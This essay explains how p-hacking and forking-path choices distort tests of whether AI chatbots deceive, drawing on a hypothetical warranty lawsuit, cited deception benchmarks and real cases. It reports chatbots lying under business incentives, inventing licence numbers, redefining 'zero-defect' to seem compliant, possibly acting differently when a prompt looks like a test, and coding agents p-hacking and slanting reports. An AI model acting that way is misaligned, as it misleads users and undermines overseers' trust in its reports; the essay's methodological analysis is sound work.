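# P-hacking and the garden of forking paths when litigants test AI systems for deception

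## What litigants test, and what the replication crisis taught about testing

P-hacking is trying several tests or analyses and reporting one because it reached statistical significance. The garden of forking paths is a related problem in which choices an investigator makes after seeing the data increase the number of false findings, even if the investigator runs only one analysis. Researchers in psychology and statistics used both ideas in the early 2010s to explain why so many published findings were unreliable. The same problems now arise in litigation, because a party can run experiments on an AI system to support or rebut a claim that the system deceives people.

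A party can put the same question to a chatbot thousands of times at little cost, and the answers vary with the wording, the model version and chance. A plaintiff who wants examples of lying can keep asking until some appear, and a company that wants evidence of honesty can do the same. The court sees only the results that each side files. How much those results show depends on the runs that were left out, so it matters whether the law requires the parties to disclose them.

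### From a false answer to a claim of deception

A chatbot that tells a customer something false may simply have the facts wrong. Language models often produce fluent falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, and a court cannot tell from one false answer whether it was a mistake or deception. The difference matters to a plaintiff who alleges fraud or must show that a company knew its product was misleading people.

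An incentive-variation test tries to distinguish deception from ignorance. The tester asks an AI system the same questions with and without a reason to lie and compares how often it says something false. A system that merely lacks the right information should err about equally often in both conditions. If the system gives more false answers when they would bring in money, ignorance does not explain the increase, and the party offers it as evidence of deception.

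*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes KnownLieBench, a careful test of this kind for customer service. Its 112 cases cover matters such as refunds, security deposits and insurance claims. The customer has a right to the remedy in 64 of them, and a refusal is correct in the other 48. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about the customer's rights, and only cases in which it recognises a valid claim count towards the results. The model then deals with a simulated customer under one of three sets of instructions: an honest control, a private business objective that favours refusal but never mentions lying, or an explicit order to deny the claim and give a false explanation. A second model grades the transcript, and a false claim counts only if the grader can quote it.

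The results differed widely between models. With only the business objective and an initially distrustful customer, GPT-5.5 made no false claims, Gemini-2.5-Flash made them in 9% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 53%. Under the explicit order, Gemini-2.5-Flash's rate rose to 88%, while GPT-5.5's stayed at zero. An expert who words the incentive too much like an order may therefore be measuring obedience, and a reader can't tell this from the final percentage alone.

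Even a well-run test does not prove intent. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) examined whether models' business advice shifts when an executive's bonus depends on it. In one trial, the bonus required operating income of $9.8 million, the forecast fell $30,000 short, and cancelling a research programme would save $75,000. The model's written reasoning included that arithmetic and a statement that the assessment had to be objective. The paper treats the shift in advice as sensitivity to the incentive, and cautions that its experiments do not establish that a model recognised a conflict of interest and then suppressed it. In court, likewise, a difference in rates can show that the instructions about money changed the answers, but showing what the company knew or wanted requires other evidence.

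Research groups already run many tests of this kind. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) scored a model as honest when its statement under pressure matched its separately elicited belief, and reported dishonest answers from roughly 83% of the models in its sample. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69% for honesty with extended reasoning on and 74% with it off. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) ran 100 trials for each pairing of model and experiment to test whether chatbots recommend sponsored products when their operator nudges them to. This incentive also exists outside the laboratory, since OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026.

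### What parties have pleaded so far

Plaintiffs and regulators have also begun to file their own conversations with chatbots, which are much rougher tests. In October 2025 the American activist Robby Starbuck sued Google for defamation over false statements by its AI products, including invented accusations of sexual assault. A public figure in the United States must prove "actual malice", which means that the people responsible knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Starbuck's complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), tries to show this partly by comparing two responses from Bard, an earlier Google chatbot. Bard had produced arguments for executing Starbuck but refused to argue that the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez should be put to death. Starbuck infers political animus in the algorithm. The comparison resembles an incentive-variation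 test, with the target's politics varied instead of the incentive, but the passage gives only one result on each side and omits the number of attempts behind them. It also omits the prompt that produced the arguments against Starbuck.

The complaint also relies on what Starbuck calls an admission. Under questioning in September 2025, Google's Gemini chatbot produced a statement that its falsehoods came from a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disagree with. Google's spokesperson replied that a creative enough user can prompt a chatbot into saying something misleading (Insurance Journal, *Conservative Activist Sues Google Over AI-Generated Statements*, 2025).

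That dispute is still open. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case. At that stage a Delaware court asks only whether a claim is possible and draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, so Adams would not infer that manipulative prompts had produced the admission. The judge left the circumstances to discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. The ruling does not make such admissions reliable, and Starbuck's own complaint gives a reason to doubt them. It quotes Bard as stating that Google had apologised to him, which he says never happened.

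Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies, which runs the role-playing site Character.AI, began with a state investigator's chat. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), he searched the site for "psychiatry", chose a character called Emilie from many results, and told it he felt sad and tired. When he asked about a Pennsylvania licence, the character claimed to have one and gave an invalid number. The state alleges unlicensed practice of medicine rather than deception, and a single conversation may be enough to support that allegation.

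The news organisation Spotlight PA then repeated the exercise elsewhere. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI*, reported false licence numbers from chatbots on five companion and role-playing sites, and none from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini under the same circumstances. One of the five results shows how much the questioner can influence the answer. When the reporter asked a character on Replika whether it was a doctor, it at first declined to give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a false licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. Anyone who saw only the last exchange would not know about the refusal.

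At least eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) mentions no experiments by the states, and *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) notes that Iowa's petition cites earlier lawsuits by parents. No court appears to have ruled yet on an incentive-variation test of a chatbot. The closest rulings on tests that a party ran but did not report come from copyright, trade mark and patent cases, so they can be applied to deception only by analogy.

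### The warranty example

Suppose a litigant runs a test that seems sound. A buyer sues a shop whose chatbot falsely said that a warranty covers water damage. The buyer's expert runs 400 conversations with the chatbot. In 200 of them, the expert includes an instruction that the chatbot earns a reward for warranty sales, and in the other 200 the expert leaves the reward out. The chatbot answers falsely in 24 conversations (12%) with the reward and 12 (6%) without it.

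Chance alone produces some difference between any two batches of conversations, so the expert needs to ask how surprising this one is. The starting point is the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect: here, that the reward makes no difference to how often the chatbot answers falsely. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. To calculate it, the expert pools the two groups, which gives 36 false answers in 400, or 9%. If 9% were the true rate in both groups, the difference between them would typically vary by

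√(0.09 × 0.91 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9 percentage points. The observed gap of 6 points is about 2.1 times that, and chance produces a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 3.6% of the time. So p is about 0.036.

An investigator calls a result statistically significant if its p-value is below a chosen threshold, the significance level, which by convention is usually 0.05. The expert's p-value of 0.036 is below that threshold. But a p-value is calculated on the assumption that there is no effect, so it cannot also be the probability that this assumption is true. The result therefore does not imply a 96.4% chance that the reward made the chatbot lie.

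A test can produce a false positive, which is a significant result when no effect exists, or a false negative, which is a failure to detect a real effect. Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the chatbot's true rates were 12% and 6%, an experiment with 200 conversations in each group would reach significance only about 55% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 360 conversations in each group. With 50 in each group, power would fall below 20%. This would help the shop, because its expert could run a small experiment, find no significant difference, and present the result as evidence of honesty.

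Nobody tells the court that the buyer's experiment was one of 72 tests. Each had its own specification, meaning one complete set of choices about model version, prompt wording, settings, exclusions, grader and measure. The p-value of 0.036 would be correct if the expert had fixed a single test in advance, but a search through 72 tests can easily produce a result like it even if the reward has no effect.

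### Four ways to go wrong

An expert who runs 72 specifications and reports one because its p-value was below 0.05 is p-hacking. The expert may be acting in good faith, since each new specification can look like an improvement on the last.

The garden of forking paths can be a problem even when the expert runs only one analysis. Suppose the expert runs one experiment, reads the transcripts, and only then decides whether "water damage should normally be fine" counts as a false answer. Different transcripts might have led to a different rule. Small choices like this can determine whether a result is significant. Fisher's exact test, another standard method for comparing two sets of counts, gives a p-value of about 0.053 on the same 24 and 12 false answers, just above the 0.05 threshold.

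Optional stopping means checking results as they arrive and ending the test when they are favourable. The buyer's expert might check the p-value after every 20 conversations and stop the first time it drops below 0.05.

Selective reporting is disclosing only some of the tests that were run. Unlike the other three, it happens after the experiments are over, and disclosure rules can address it most directly.

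### The replication crisis

Psychologists saw the damage from these habits when they repeated published experiments. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recounts the history. In the best-known effort, the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 project, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. The effects in the replications were about half as large as in the originals. A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false, because the second study may have missed a real effect or differed in some way that mattered. But the gap was far too wide to be explained by chance. Fraud played a smaller part than researchers' freedom to decide when to stop collecting data, whom to exclude, what to measure and what to publish, which critics had by then already identified as a likely cause.

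The main remedy was preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. This separates exploratory work, which looks for patterns, from confirmatory work, which runs a new test whose specification and analysis the investigator fixed before seeing any of its results. Early evidence suggests that preregistration helps, since preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results.

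Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI systems need the same discipline more urgently, because trying another version is so much easier. A psychologist has to recruit and pay more participants, while another configuration of a chatbot experiment takes seconds and costs pennies. The published paper usually does not mention the abandoned versions. Vaccaro's proposed template therefore asks researchers to disclose their pilot work too, including how many prompts they tried and which models they tested. Trying fifteen wordings before settling on one is not necessarily improper, since developing a prompt is often a legitimate part of designing the experiment. Readers still need the number, because the researcher may have kept that wording for the result it gave. By that standard, the buyer's expert would have to report the other 71 tests.

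## The choices open to someone testing an AI system for lying

The buyer's expert could arrive at 72 tests without doing anything odd. The question "does this chatbot lie for money?" leaves open which version to test, what to tell it about the money and which answers count as lies. For each of these, the buyer's expert usually has to choose among several defensible options, and the shop's expert can defend different ones.

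Vaccaro lists 31 such choices, in seven groups, for experiments on AI systems in general. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to the warranty test.

| Group | Choices in Vaccaro's catalogue | An example from the warranty test |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Family, version, randomness settings, computing budget, raw or further-trained model | The version the buyer used, or today's |
| Its surroundings | Memory, tools, placement of standing instructions, number of agents, timing of requests | Whether the chatbot can look up the warranty |
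| The prompt | Wording, worked examples, length, retrieved documents, order of instructions | A neutral question or a leading one |
| The design | Tasks, test cases, number of samples | Water damage only, or every exclusion |
| Handling of responses | Coding rules, refusals, validity criteria, retries | Whether "please contact support" is an answer |
| The analysis | Outcome, averaging, statistical test, adjustments, number of metrics, exclusions | The test that gives p = 0.036, or Fisher's, which gives 0.053 |
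| Reporting | Selective reporting, exploration presented as planned, undisclosed pilot studies | Filing one result out of 72 |

Standard AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but everyone uses the same questions and scoring methods, so there is little to vary. Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI behaviour are as cheap to rerun as benchmarks and as flexible as psychology experiments. A dozen wordings, three models and four randomness settings already combine to make 144 specifications.

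To show the effect, Vaccaro simulated tests of anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The simulation covered every combination of nine models, three system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. On Vaccaro's index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed a human-like effect and present their agreement as a robustness check. Vaccaro intends this only as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models really anchor. The spread probably reflects both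 noise and real differences between models and questions, and a party that wants a particular answer can use either.

Because tests cost little to run, the other side can also rerun a reported one, which will often show when a result came from luck. But if a result depends on one odd wording and one model version, rerunning the same specification will produce it again. To detect that dependence, the other side needs to know about the wordings that failed.

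### The system and its instructions

Models differ widely in how often they deceive. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 720 software-engineering requests in Chinese and English. In half of them, the user wants something impossible, such as proof that a program has no defects. A response counts as deceptive if the model identifies the problem in its written reasoning but presents the goal as achievable in its answer. With no reward or pressure, GPT-5.5 did this in 2.5% of cases and Gemini-3.5-Flash in 91%.

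A litigant can't usually swap the defendant's model for a worse one, but can often choose between versions. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, examined how often a misleading result survives a change of model. They used two tasks with known answers: spotting AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before the public had such tools, and comparing the calories in two days' meals. When one of their 11 configurations produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next release in about 73% of cases. Some of these effects may have vanished because they were noise to begin with, since the threshold for a false effect was low. In the calorie task, the correct figure was 50% and significance would have required 59%, but they counted anything from 53% upwards.

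A result from one version is therefore weak evidence about another. The buyer can test every version still available and report the worst result. The shop can fix the problem and test the current version, although the buyer talked to an older one. Results may also depend on how the tester reaches the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports such a difference for social sycophancy, the tendency to protect a user's self-image. An expert who queries the underlying model directly may not be testing what customers used on the shop's website.

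The system prompt can change the result even more. When Liu and colleagues added an instruction to be honest, with permission to refuse, deceptive answers to impossible requests fell from 63% to 18% across four models. A developer could add such an instruction for the test, and a plaintiff could leave out one that the shop uses. The obvious choice is the prompt in use when the customer asked, but the shop may have the only copy.

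### The reason to lie

Liu and colleagues wrote each request in three forms: neutral, with a promised reward, and with pressure such as a warning about the consequences of failure. These are some of the rates of deception on the impossible requests, with 120 responses behind each figure for a single model:

| Model | Neutral | Reward | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 55.0% |
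| GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 49.2% | 71.7% |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| All seven models | 49.9% | 55.6% | 68.5% |

An expert who offered GPT-5.5 a reward would report almost no deception, while one who applied pressure would report deception in more than half of cases. With GLM-5.2, the reward test suggests that incentives make the model more honest, and the pressure test suggests that they make it less honest. A party that ran both tests could file an accurate report of whichever result it preferred.

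The plaintiff can also word the prompt more like an order. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), an instruction that merely put the task first could increase deception when the goal was ambiguous. The expert therefore has to decide where an incentive becomes an instruction, without a clear boundary between them.

The expert also chooses what to compare the incentive with. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence that AI systems "scheme", meaning roughly that they covertly pursue aims of their own, and compared it with the earlier effort to show that apes can learn language. They urged researchers to rely less on anecdotes and to include proper control conditions, but did not dismiss the possibility of scheming. Some later work includes such controls. Liu and colleagues used a neutral condition,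 and *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) compared pressure on a model to change its answer with a neutral request to reconsider, and found clearly different patterns of response. Without that comparison, a model that changed its answer only because it reconsidered would seem to have given in to pressure.

In the warranty test, the control omits the reward, so the two groups also differ in the length and tone of their instructions. A stricter control would offer a reward for something irrelevant, such as polite closing remarks. The shop could even use a control that already contains some sales pressure, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups.

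The realism of the scenario can also affect the result. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to check whether prompts from deception tests register as tests. The probe classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts as tests, depending on the dataset. This doesn't establish that the models behaved differently as a result, but either side could exploit the variation. If a model is more careful when a prompt looks like a test, an artificial scenario helps the developer. If the scenario is obviously fictional, the model may play along with a falsehood, which the plaintiff can count as a lie.

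### Asking the questions

The wording of a request can change a model's answer even when it doesn't ask for anything false. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a model fixed summaries of statistical results and varied only the request around them, collecting 30 responses for each of 16 combinations of summary and request. When the data contained a genuine effect, the model never misstated the finding after a neutral request, but misstated it in 29 of 30 responses after a request for brutal criticism. When asked to search hard for significance, it misdescribed an inconclusive small study all 30 times, mostly by stating too firmly that there was no effect. But when another variable explained the apparent effect, the model made no misstatements in 120 responses across all the wordings.

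A litigant who varies the wording may find a large effect on one question and none on another. The buyer's expert might ask, "It covers water damage, doesn't it?" while the shop's expert might ask the chatbot to quote the relevant clause. The choice of language can also matter. Liu and colleagues found no significant overall difference between Chinese and English, but on impossible requests Qwen3.7-Max's rate was 13 percentage points higher in English and Kimi-K2.6's was 5 points higher in Chinese.

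Longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to get something wrong. If each answer has a 1% chance of being false, and the answers are independent, a 20-answer conversation has an 18% chance of containing at least one falsehood. The buyer gains by holding long conversations and scoring each as a whole, and the shop gains by asking single questions. The questioner can also steer the conversation, as the Spotlight PA reporter did with the Replika character.

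A short test may not predict behaviour in a long one. The best-known short test, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), compares what a model states under pressure with its answers to neutral questions about the same fact. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' scores on that benchmark with their success as the impostor in a multi-step social deduction game, and found no statistically significant relationship. Twelve models are too few to rule one out, and winning the game takes skill as well as willingness to deceive.

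Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so asking the same question 200 times does not produce 200 separate observations, and a false answer that one customer in 20 would receive may never appear. The shop therefore benefits from testing at zero, while the buyer benefits from a high temperature and thousands of attempts, which bring out rare falsehoods. Temperature may matter less for average rates of deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), which tested 16 models, found that temperature was not a main driver of the results.

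Retries are riskier because the tester decides when to use them. An expert who reruns every vague reply until the system gives a definite one may turn harmless evasions into lies, or into truthful answers. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* avoided this by allowing only one attempt per request.

If the expert leaves refusals alone, the expert must still decide how to count them. Suppose that 80 of the 200 conversations with a reward end in a refusal and 24 in a false answer. The rate of false answers is 12% of all conversations but 20% of those in which the chatbot answered. Ren and colleagues keep evasions in the total and do not count them as lies, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lied in 26.6% of examples, gets an honesty score of 73.4%. No model in their main comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of examples. A developer would quote the honesty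 score and a plaintiff the rate of open honesty, although both come from the same responses.

### Grading the answers

Most of these studies use a second language model to grade the responses, because reading thousands of transcripts is slow. The graders are fairly accurate. Ren and colleagues' automated grading matched manual labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. Liu and colleagues compared three candidate graders with human labels on 100 responses and found agreement of 88%, 89% and 94%. Their two human labellers had initially agreed with each other about 91% of the time.

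Errors of that size still matter when the effect is small. If a grader wrongly marked 6% of truthful answers as false, it would add about 11 to the 12 false answers in the buyer's no-reward group. Errors that are equally common in both groups tend to hide a difference between them, which helps the shop, but errors that depend on the condition can create a difference. Liu and colleagues' grader was given the user's whole request, including any reward or threat, and could in principle have graded similar answers differently because of it. An expert can avoid this by hiding the condition from the grader. The wording of the grading question also matters. Balani and Panda cite a test by Hwang and colleagues (2026) in which some grading models gave inconsistent verdicts on the same content in as many as 66% of cases, depending on whether the question was phrased positively or negatively.

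In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how such errors affect conclusions. They used 18 models and several versions of the prompts to repeat 37 labelling tasks, such as classifying a text's ideology, from 21 published social-science studies. They then used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared each conclusion with the one the reference labels supported. Larger models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses and the smallest models for about half, mostly because they missed real effects.

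Those error rates apply to someone who picks a reasonable model and prompt in good faith. Someone who picks them to get a particular result can produce errors far more often. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed, at least one of the combinations that Baumann and colleagues tried produced a significant one. Where the effect was real, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in 68.3%. The prompt accounted, on average, for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of error, but having many combinations of model and prompt to choose from lets a tester select a wrong result.

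None of those tasks concerned deception, but deciding whether a reply misstates a warranty is the same kind of labelling. The study also found error rates approaching 70% where p-values were close to 0.05, as the buyer's 0.036 is. With 100 human labels and no model labels, false positives fell to around 10%. A person could read all 400 conversations in the warranty test within a few days, so an expert who relies on a model alone should have to explain why.

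Naming a well-known benchmark does not settle the choice of grader either. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) used Ren and colleagues' benchmark but replaced its grader, GPT-4o, with GPT-5-mini to save money. The change may not have affected the scores, but it shows that two scores on the same benchmark can come from different graders.

### What counts as deception, and which number to report

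A grader also needs a definition of deception. Ren and colleagues require a definite statement that contradicts the model's belief, which excludes lies of omission. They establish the belief by asking the model three times without pressure. Liu and colleagues check whether the model's written reasoning shows that it recognized the problem, and they classified only 2% of responses to the neutral impossible requests as mere errors. Both methods are meant to separate deception from ignorance. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and its answers without pressure may not reveal what it would "believe" in another context.

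A developer will prefer a narrow definition of deception, and a plaintiff a broad one. When Liu and colleagues pressured GPT-5.5 to meet an impossible request, a guarantee of defect-free software, it redefined "zero-defect" as having no open blocking defects within the current tests and concluded that the system passed. Every sentence might be literally true, but a reader could easily be deceived. In the other half of their benchmark, users openly ask for help misleading someone else, and substantial help counts as deception. GPT-5.5's neutral rate was 44% on these requests and 2.5% on impossible ones. A plaintiff who included both kinds could describe the model as often deceptive, while a developer who included only impossible requests could describe it as almost always honest.

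Researchers have the same difficulty with related terms. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers use "sycophancy" for behaviour ranging from agreement with a false claim to excessive praise, which makes results hard to compare. An expert can therefore cite published research to support more than one definition.

After the labeling is done, the expert still has to choose which figure to report. From the same results, the buyer can say that the reward doubled the rate of false answers, and the shop can say that the chatbot avoided a false answer in 88% of conversations even with the reward. An average across versions can hide one bad version, and a worst-case figure can make a rare failure look typical.

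### Handing the analysis to an AI agent

An expert can now leave some of these choices to coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, which can analyse the data and report a conclusion. Asher and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents search for statistically significant results. As Balani and Panda describe the study, two agents analysed four published political-science datasets with null or near-null results. Their estimates stayed stable under ordinary instructions, and they refused direct requests for a significant result, calling this scientific misconduct. When the request was framed differently, the agents complied and searched systematically through specifications. The estimates grew most where the research design left more room for choice.

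Newer agents sometimes need less encouragement to p-hack. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. A sound procedure would produce a significant result about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of runs, GPT-6.1-Sol did so in 88%, and the highest rate among the four was 98%. Behaviour varied between tasks. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to one specification, while GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable. On another dataset, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still chose its analysis 2.4 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's assurance that it did not search for a favourable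 result is therefore poor evidence.

An expert who uses an AI agent to run the tests might get a favourable result without asking for one. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about four scientific questions, such as whether coffee is good for health, and told them all to analyse the same data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models and reported one. The conclusions followed the assigned beliefs, and on the immigration question this happened even after the researchers had scrambled the data to remove any real relationship. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, and most human reviewers passed 31 of the 40 they checked. Each analysis cost about $1.68. In court, an agent that knows which side hired the expert could produce a slanted report that a competent reviewer would pass, because the report would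 leave out the other models the agent had fitted.

The agents' choice of methods may also matter less than the rule for turning an estimate into a claim. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two, and its full title describes the agents as "empirically consistent" but "interpretively vulnerable". A lawyer who reads only the expert's conclusion would miss a change in that rule.

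### Counting the buyer's tests

The buyer's expert varied only the framing, the version of the chatbot and the measure. The six framings were a commission on each warranty, a sales target, a bonus, a ranking against other chatbots, praise from a manager and a threat of replacement. The expert tried each framing on four versions of the chatbot. The three measures were outright false statements as a share of all conversations, outright false statements as a share of the conversations in which the chatbot answered, and misleading answers of any kind.

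That makes 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 specifications. Because the expert can apply all three measures to the same transcripts, the search takes only 24 sets of 400 conversations. At two cents each, the 9,600 conversations cost $192. The expert kept the question, the temperature and the grader fixed. Two options for each of those would have raised the number of specifications to 576.

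## How searching and stopping produce false findings

### The chance of at least one false positive

Suppose the reward makes no difference under any of the buyer's 72 specifications. Each test still has a 5% chance of a false positive. Call that significance level a and the number of tests k. A single test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − a. If the tests are independent, so that the result of one does not help to predict the others, all of them avoid it with probability (1 − a)^k. The probability of at least one false positive is therefore

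1 − (1 − a)^k.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a family of tests, meaning the tests that are counted together. It is about 23% for five tests and passes one half at 14. For the buyer's 72 tests, it is 1 − 0.95^72, or about 97.5%, and the expected number of false positives is 72 × 0.05 = 3.6.

About half of these false positives would help the buyer. The p-value covers differences in either direction, so in the other half the chatbot would seem more honest when it had a reward. The chance of at least one false positive that favours the buyer is 1 − 0.975^72, or about 84%. The shop could run the same search and file a result that favours the shop.

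The buyer's p-value of 0.036 looks weak because, even if there is no effect, the lowest p-value from 72 independent tests is below 0.01 about half the time. The 97.5% figure, like a p-value, assumes that there is no effect, so it is not the probability that the buyer's finding is false. The reward may really make the chatbot lie. But a search this large was likely to produce a significant result whether or not it does, so finding one does little to show which is true.

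The buyer's tests also overlap. The expert applied three measures to each of the 24 sets of conversations, and a set that happens to have many outright falsehoods in its reward group will probably look bad on all three. If the measures always agreed, the 72 tests would amount to 24, and the chance of at least one false positive would be 71%. The true chance probably lies between that and 97.5%. Reusing one no-reward group for several framings would create more overlap and lower the chance further. The expected number of false positives stays at 3.6, because overlap only makes them come in clusters.

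If there was no real effect, a single test by the buyer's expert had a 3.6% chance of producing a p-value of 0.036 or lower, while 72 independent tests had about a 93% chance of producing at least one that low. A judge who sees only the p-value cannot tell these situations apart. The judge also needs to know how many tests the expert tried and roughly how much they overlapped. The same arithmetic applies if a lawyer hires several experts and calls only the one whose test came out well.

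*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) offers a partial defence of the lone p-value. It argues that an inference from one reported test concerns only that test, so the unreported tests do not change its error rate, and that the family-wise rate matters only for a claim about the whole series. This defence would be fair if the expert had chosen the test without regard to its result, but the buyer's expert filed this test because it was significant, and would otherwise have filed a different one or none.

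### Four ordinary freedoms

An investigator can run a high risk of a false finding with fewer than 72 tests. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated four common kinds of freedom that psychologists have when they run a study. They generated 15,000 random samples with no real effect, starting with 20 observations in each group, and checked how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant at the 5% level. The third column below gives a rough equivalent from the warranty test.

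| Freedom | What the simulated researcher could do | Equivalent for the buyer's expert | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Test either of two related measures, or their average | Count outright falsehoods, misleading answers or a blend | 9.5% |
| Sample size | Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails, and test again | Run another batch of conversations after a disappointing one | 7.7% |
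| Extra variables | Adjust for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | Adjust for the customer's language, or report an effect in one language | 11.7% |
| Conditions | Run three conditions and compare any two, or look for a trend across all three | Try three sizes of reward and drop one | 12.6% |

Each of these freedoms had a modest effect alone, but combining them raised the false-positive rate further. The first two together gave 14.4%, the first three 30.9%, and all four 60.7%, so a researcher who used all of them was more likely than not to find an effect that did not exist. A stricter threshold did not solve the problem, since 21.5% of the samples still produced a p-value below 0.01.

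The results also show that overlap between measures can lower the false positive rate. Choosing between two measures and their average involves three tests, which would give a rate of 14.3% if they were independent. Because the two measures had a correlation of 0.5, the actual rate was 9.5%. If the buyer's three measures overlapped to the same degree, searching 24 sets of conversations would produce at least one false positive about 91% of the time.

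Simmons and colleagues thought their figures might be too low for real research. They had left out other common choices, such as which participants to exclude and whether to treat early data as a pilot study. They also doubted that anyone could reliably correct for these choices afterwards, because it is often unclear which ones contributed to a finding.

They then used the same freedoms in a real experiment to get a statistically significant result for something impossible. Students who listened to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, than students who heard a different song (p = 0.040). Everything in the short report was true, but it described only 20 of the 34 students, leaving out a third group that heard another song. It also didn't mention that the researchers had checked the results after roughly every ten participants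 and collected ten other measures. The reported analysis adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33. An expert's report that contains only true statements could mislead a court in the same way.

### When there was only one analysis

An expert accused of p-hacking may truthfully reply that they ran only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths* why this isn't a complete answer. A researcher may look at the data and run the one test that seems to suit it, but would have run another if the data had been different. Gelman and Loken write this as T(y; φ(y)), where T is the test, y is the data and φ stands for the analytic choices, which depend on y. Such researchers often think it is enough to say that they didn't try many tests, but it would be enough only if they had also fixed their choices in advance.

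A p-value compares the observed result with others that chance could have produced, so its meaning depends on what the researcher would have done with those other results. If other random patterns in the data would have led the researcher to run other tests, the false-positive rate must include the ones that would have been significant, even though nobody ran them. Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticise researchers for analyses they never performed, because anyone who relies on a p-value has already accepted reasoning about data that never occurred.

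Gelman and Loken discuss a study which reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. The researchers had combined the two colours, but a difference in either one alone would also have fitted their theory. They counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days, while another study, published in the same journal that year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Gelman and Loken accept that the first group had a hypothesis in advance and did not search the data for a significant result, but the hypothesis was loose enough for many different patterns to confirm it.

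Miao and colleagues could see how such paths diverge because their AI agents logged every step. In the first round of analysis, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. Two agents, one with an anti-immigration belief and one with a pro-immigration belief, then found essentially the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration reduces support, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result and decided to control for them. Either response can be reasonable. The gap between the two camps' results widened over ten rounds, and widened again when the agents chose which analysis to report.

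Revising prompts can also produce false findings. Vaccaro points out that psychologists usually fix their materials before collecting data, while people who experiment on AI systems often keep revising the prompt in response to the system's outputs.

An honest expert trying to write a good question for the shop's chatbot might plan 200 conversations in each group and read the transcripts halfway through. If the chatbot has given more false answers with the reward, the question seems to be working, and the expert finishes the experiment. If it hasn't, the expert can usually find a reason in the transcripts. Perhaps the question was vague, or the chatbot kept sending customers to the support desk. The expert then rewords the question, sets the old transcripts aside as a pilot and starts again. Eventually the expert completes one experiment at its full size and calculates a single p-value.

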